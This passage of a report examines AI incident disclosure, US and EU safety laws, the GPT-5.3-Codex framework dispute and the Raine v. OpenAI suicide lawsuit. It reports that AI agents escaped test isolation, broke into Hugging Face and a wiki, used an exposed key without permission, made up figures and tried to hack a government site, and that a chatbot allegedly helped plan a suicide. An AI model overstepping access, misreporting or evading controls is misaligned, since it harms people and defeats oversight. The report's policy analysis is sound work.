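The repairs of July 5 and 6 met the first condition, since OpenAI made them before restarting the tests, but they failed the second. The new monitoring met both. OpenAI built it in response to one incident, and it caught a different one. The isolation is harder to classify because OpenAI redesigned it broadly, with several layers instead of a block on the July route, but a model still found a gap within weeks.

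Mowshowitz drew a similar distinction in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, after OpenAI took another unreleased model offline to build new safeguards. He praised the pause and the candid report. He wrote that learning from failures can work if the company uses them to find the underlying problem, but that a company that patches one marginal issue after another is "sitting on a time bomb." In his view, the underlying problem was that the models would break their restrictions to finish a task, and better monitoring does not change that.

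OpenAI seems to accept part of this criticism. CyberScoop reports that the company called the Hugging Face breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. The September incident suggests that OpenAI's alignment work still needs improvement, because the model misbehaved even though its training rewards already penalized the behavior correctly.

So an outsider should probably give OpenAI more credit for preparing to catch the next escape than for making models less likely to attempt one. The same two conditions apply to Anthropic's November delay, which came before its next model existed but after months of similar incidents.

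### The deadlines OpenAI set itself

Incidents during testing are easy to keep quiet because no customer sees them. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and that OpenAI officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* (The Business Times) notes that the company had acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public.

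On September 16, OpenAI published a voluntary system for reporting misalignment, which it defines broadly as behavior inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can propose an incident for disclosure. Staff then assign it to one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes:

- For incidents that are ready to disclose, OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
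- For incidents that need a minor investigation, it aims for 12 business days.
- For complex incidents, including those where it may have to notify another organization, there is no fixed deadline.

These targets were much faster than OpenAI's earlier practice. OpenAI released six incident reports with the new system, and *Self-generated prompts & deception*, in Financial Express, gives the dates when OpenAI discovered several of the incidents. It reported the most recent of these 38 days after discovering it on August 9, and at least two others 114 days after discovering them on May 25. In one of the May incidents, a model used an exposed access key without permission and then made up the figures it had failed to find.

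OpenAI easily met the new target for the September 20 incident. The incident happened on a Sunday, and the press was reporting the company's account by the following Sunday, at most five business days later.

Later disclosures are harder to judge. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that a continuing review had found its agents using several US government websites in unexpected ways. The research lab Transluce, which was investigating separately, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). OpenAI had not announced that attempt.

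On October 16, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

The October cases missed both numerical targets if the time is counted from when an incident happens. If it is counted from when OpenAI discovers the incident or assigns it to a track, the company may have met them, and the slow track had no target. The most serious incidents are also the most likely to need a long investigation or a notice to another organization, so the deadlines are weakest for the cases the public has most reason to hear about.

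OpenAI could let others check its record by giving four dates in every report: when the incident happened, when an employee or monitor first detected it, when staff chose a track, and when the company published. In the Hugging Face case, the second date would have shown that the first warnings came in May.

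## What must be shown to regulators and courts?

OpenAI set its own deadlines for reporting misaligned behavior and can change them, but the European Union and three US states have passed laws with binding deadlines. Rules that make a company put something in writing by launch day are the most useful for establishing whether it tested the model first. Incident reports come later and mainly cover what went wrong.

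### Records due by launch

These are the main rules as they stood in December 2026:

| Rule | Due by launch | Due after a serious incident | Who sees the launch record | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Model report on risks, tests and safeguards | First report in 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office | Yes, for companies that sign |
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework and transparency report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | The public | Since January 1, 2026 |
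| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California | 72 hours | The public | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same as California, plus yearly audits | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk | The public | From January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | Nothing compulsory, but up to 30 days of government access | Nothing compulsory | Federal agencies | Yes, but voluntary |

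The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Companies can show compliance by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). According to CSET, companies that sign it get less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways.

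artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that a signatory must give the AI Office a model report before release, covering risk analysis, safeguards and outside evaluations. The code allows the full report to arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim report immediately. The model report is the most detailed launch record that any of the five rules requires, but the public may see only a summary.

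California's SB 53 relies more on publication. A large developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's risk thresholds, its use of outside testers, and how it weighs its assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. If the company materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It must also publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" releasing a new or substantially modified model, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*.

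The transparency report must include the model's release date and the results of the company's catastrophic risk assessments. Mondaq's list of the required contents doesn't include the dates of the tests, so a company could comply even if it finished testing the night before launch. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The harm from a chatbot that flatters its users or an image editor that generates fake nude images of strangers falls far below that threshold.

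SB 53 creates an earlier record too, though the public can't see it. Normally every three months, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. According to the California Legislature, companies can submit the summaries confidentially. If a company sent a summary in March about a model it released in May, the state would have dated evidence of an assessment before launch.

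New York's final RAISE Act, which Davis Polk reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, also requires large developers to publish a framework and adhere to it. The Illinois law adds something that the other two lack. From January 2028, an independent auditor must examine each large developer every year, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The auditor has to be free of financial conflicts, check compliance with the law and assess the company's internal controls. A redacted report must be public within 30 days, according to Greenberg Traurig. (Summaries differ on when the Illinois transparency reports begin. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, gives January 2028 for these as well.)

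An auditor with access to a company's internal controls could find out when the company ran its tests. But a yearly audit may come many months after a launch, so it is better at discouraging false records than at preventing the launch of a badly tested model.

President Trump's executive order creates the weakest legal duty of the five. It sets up government access to models for up to 30 days before release, which Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes as voluntary. It also sets up classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency administers, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models, as quoted in UPI's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence*. A company that takes part could cite a dated government test, but the public couldn't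 check the classified results. Despite the voluntary process, the government used export controls to force Fable 5 offline ten days later.

### Records due only after harm

Under the EU code, the deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. A company has two days if its model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, as BCLP notes. It has 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that takes longer to recognize its own agents gets a later deadline.

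*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives New York's deadline as 72 hours and California's as 15 days. Carahsoft, a software vendor, gives the Illinois deadline as 72 hours, or 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

According to IRMI, a New York incident report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The state could not learn from these items whether the company had tested for the hazard beforehand.

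Many incidents also fall outside the definitions. SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- somebody accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

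OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This is partly because nobody was physically hurt and the known damage was nowhere near $1 billion, which leaves only the fourth kind of incident in the law's definitions. The state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that this raised the risk of a catastrophe. One of the year's most serious AI incidents therefore became public because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to announce it. OpenAI now wants California to strengthen the law.

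### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

SB 53 requires a company to follow a framework that the company writes itself. The first prominent dispute over this arrangement began in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect, when OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as its first to reach "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework required models with this rating to have safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. The group claimed that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards and might therefore have broken California law, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

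OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and explained that OpenAI had meant to require these safeguards only when high cyber capability comes with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had completed the full testing process and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law.

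The two sides mostly disagree about what the framework means. OpenAI admitted in the card that its monitoring of internal use happened after the fact and would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. That admission would largely prove the Midas Project's case if its reading of the framework is right. Under OpenAI's reading, the case depends on whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and expert judgment.

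Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the original wording was clear. The timing also counts somewhat against OpenAI, because it published its clarification in the card for the model that the stricter reading would have affected. It could have amended the framework before the launch.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, would have to bring any case under SB 53. His office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, so the allegation remains unconfirmed. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had put these safeguards in place, this time because of the Hugging Face attack. But that attack involved other models and is not evidence of what the framework required in February.

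Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the Midas Project's view of several similar cases. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit didn't apply to a coding model. SB 53 was not yet in force. A similar release today could lead to a penalty, though the maximum is $1 million per violation.

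In February 2026, Google released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored more than twice as high on a reasoning test as Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 31.1%. When asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later said that it had done additional ones. Under SB 53, the update would need its own report if it counted as a new model or a "substantially modified" one.

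Gallagher also points out that Anthropic wrote a separate, less detailed framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Anyone who wants to know whether a company broke the law needs to check which document the law covers. The law lets a company comply fully with a weak framework. A reasonable argument for leaving companies this much freedom is that the technology changes too quickly for legislators to write good technical standards.

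### Why courts distrust later repairs

After somebody is harmed, their lawyers will want to show the jury how the company has since changed its product. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence often prevents this. If a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the other side can't use that measure to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in the product or its design, or the need for a warning.

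A judge may still admit the repair for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness. If the company disputes that a precaution was feasible, the other side can use the repair to prove that it was. For example, if an engineer testifies that no filter could have caught a harmful answer, but the company installed one a month after the incident, the judge could let the jury hear about the filter.

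The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons for it. The one it considered stronger is that companies may put off repairs if they expect the repairs to be used against them. The other is that a repair is weak proof of earlier fault, because a careful company would also make changes after an accident. The committee quoted Baron Bramwell, an English judge, who in 1869 rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before."

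The first reason concerns the effects of trials, so news readers can largely ignore it. The second also applies outside court. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a widely reported death, 90% of companies that had tested adequately would add new protections, as would 95% of those that had not. An observer who initially put the probability of adequate testing at 50% should lower it only to about 49% after seeing a company add protections.

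If a company adds a feature within a month of a lawsuit, it probably could have built that feature a year earlier. It may have failed to do so because nobody had thought of the hazard, or because someone proposed the feature and a manager rejected it. Only records from before the harm can show which explanation is correct.

The rule covers repairs, but usually not a company's analysis of what happened. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a federal appeals court in Boston held that tests and reports made after an accident are generally outside the rule. In the case of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, the rollback would be a repair, while OpenAI's account of how it had approved the update would be an analysis. The account is more useful to an outside reader than the rollback because it describes what OpenAI's testers had noticed before the launch.

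### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a San Francisco court on August 26, 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They alleged that the chatbot, running on GPT-4o, had encouraged him to keep his thoughts from his family and helped him plan his death.

The Raines also alleged that OpenAI moved GPT-4o's launch forward to May 13, 2024, to get ahead of a Google event the next day, and compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. When the Washington Post reported in 2024 that the tests were rushed, OpenAI told the newspaper it had not cut corners.

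OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4o in August 2024, almost three months after the launch. The company wrote that outside red teamers had worked with various snapshots of the model from early March to late June, so some testing began two months before the launch and some continued after it. This doesn't settle the matter, because the Post's report was about tests for catastrophic risks, and both accounts could be true if the single week refers to the last round of those tests.

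Even if the Raines are right about the week of testing, they would still need to connect it to Adam's death. More time to test for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons might not have revealed how the model handled long conversations about suicide. A stronger claim would be that OpenAI had planned a relevant test and dropped it, or had never planned one for a hazard it could foresee.

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In September it announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, and at the end of the month it introduced parental controls. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable, and be notified if the system detected signs of acute distress.

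These protections are weak evidence that the testing in 2024 was inadequate, for the reason Bramwell gave. The admission about long conversations is more informative, but what it shows depends on when OpenAI learned of the problem. If OpenAI knew in 2024, it released and kept selling a product that it knew could fail in a life-or-death situation. If it learned only from Adam's case, its tests had missed the fault, and the remaining question is whether they should have caught it.

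The case is in a state court, so the federal rule doesn't apply. California has a similar rule for negligence claims, but the state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it doesn't cover strict liability claims, which require proof that the product was defective but not that the defendant was careless. The Raines made both kinds of claim, so a jury might be allowed to consider the parental controls when deciding whether ChatGPT was defective, but not when deciding whether OpenAI was negligent.

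In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had twice weakened its instructions on how models should handle suicide and self-harm, in May 2024 and February 2025. Both dates are before Adam's death, so the allegation bears more directly on what OpenAI did beforehand than anything it added afterward does. Outsiders can check part of the allegation by comparing dated versions of the Model Spec, but they can't check how the changes affected the model that way.

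OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied causing the death. It argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT by getting around its protections, and that its terms barred people under 18 from using the service without a parent's consent. It also said that he had had suicidal thoughts before he began using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If that number is right, OpenAI had a safeguard in place before the death, but the system also repeatedly detected that he was at risk without ending the conversations.

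When OpenAI filed its answer, no court had decided whether the company had shortened its tests, whether ChatGPT was defective or what had caused the death. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that Bonta had called the death "avoidable" that September, but this was an official's opinion and not a legal finding.

### What internal records could settle

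Before a trial, each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other. Rule 407 limits what a jury hears, but it doesn't stop lawyers from obtaining records about a repair. Several of the open questions about OpenAI depend on documents of this kind:

| Question | Record that could settle it | What the public has |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI cut GPT-4o's tests to a week? | The test plan from before the launch date moved, and dated logs of each test | A newspaper report, a late system card and the parties' claims |
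| Did staff ask for more time? | Messages and minutes from the launch decision | Claims by the Raines and former employees |
| When did OpenAI learn that safeguards weakened in long conversations? | Earlier test results and user complaints | An admission dated August 26, 2025 |
| Did work on parental controls begin before the lawsuit? | Design documents and records of code changes | The dates of the announcements |
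| What did the disputed line in the Preparedness Framework mean? | Drafts and comments from when OpenAI wrote it | The final wording and OpenAI's later explanation |

State investigators can also demand records. California Attorney General Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI about its cybersecurity incidents in the autumn of 2026, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office sued OpenAI on November 16. Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

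The state based its case on older, broader laws. It accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, including misleading statements about safety, and of creating a public nuisance. It also says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the state's claims.

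OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It said it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem since the attack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The warnings its staff received in May and June are much better evidence about fault than the safeguards it added after July.

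A lawsuit won't necessarily make such records public. Judges can seal trade secrets, companies can withhold confidential legal advice, and a settlement can end a case before anyone decides which account is true. A complaint contains evidence selected by one side, so readers should treat it as cautiously as a company's announcement.

Lawsuits can also discourage companies from keeping good records. Rule 407 protects repairs made after an injury, but not test results from before it. In the card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI disclosed that testers had found six complete universal jailbreaks of one of its cybersecurity safeguards. It judged them "not blocking" and planned to fix them. This disclosure is good evidence of testing before launch, but if someone later used one of the jailbreaks to cause harm, it would also be evidence that OpenAI had known about the weakness. A cautious lawyer might advise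 another company to record less. The Illinois audits could make that riskier from 2028 if auditors treat a missing test record as a failure of internal controls.
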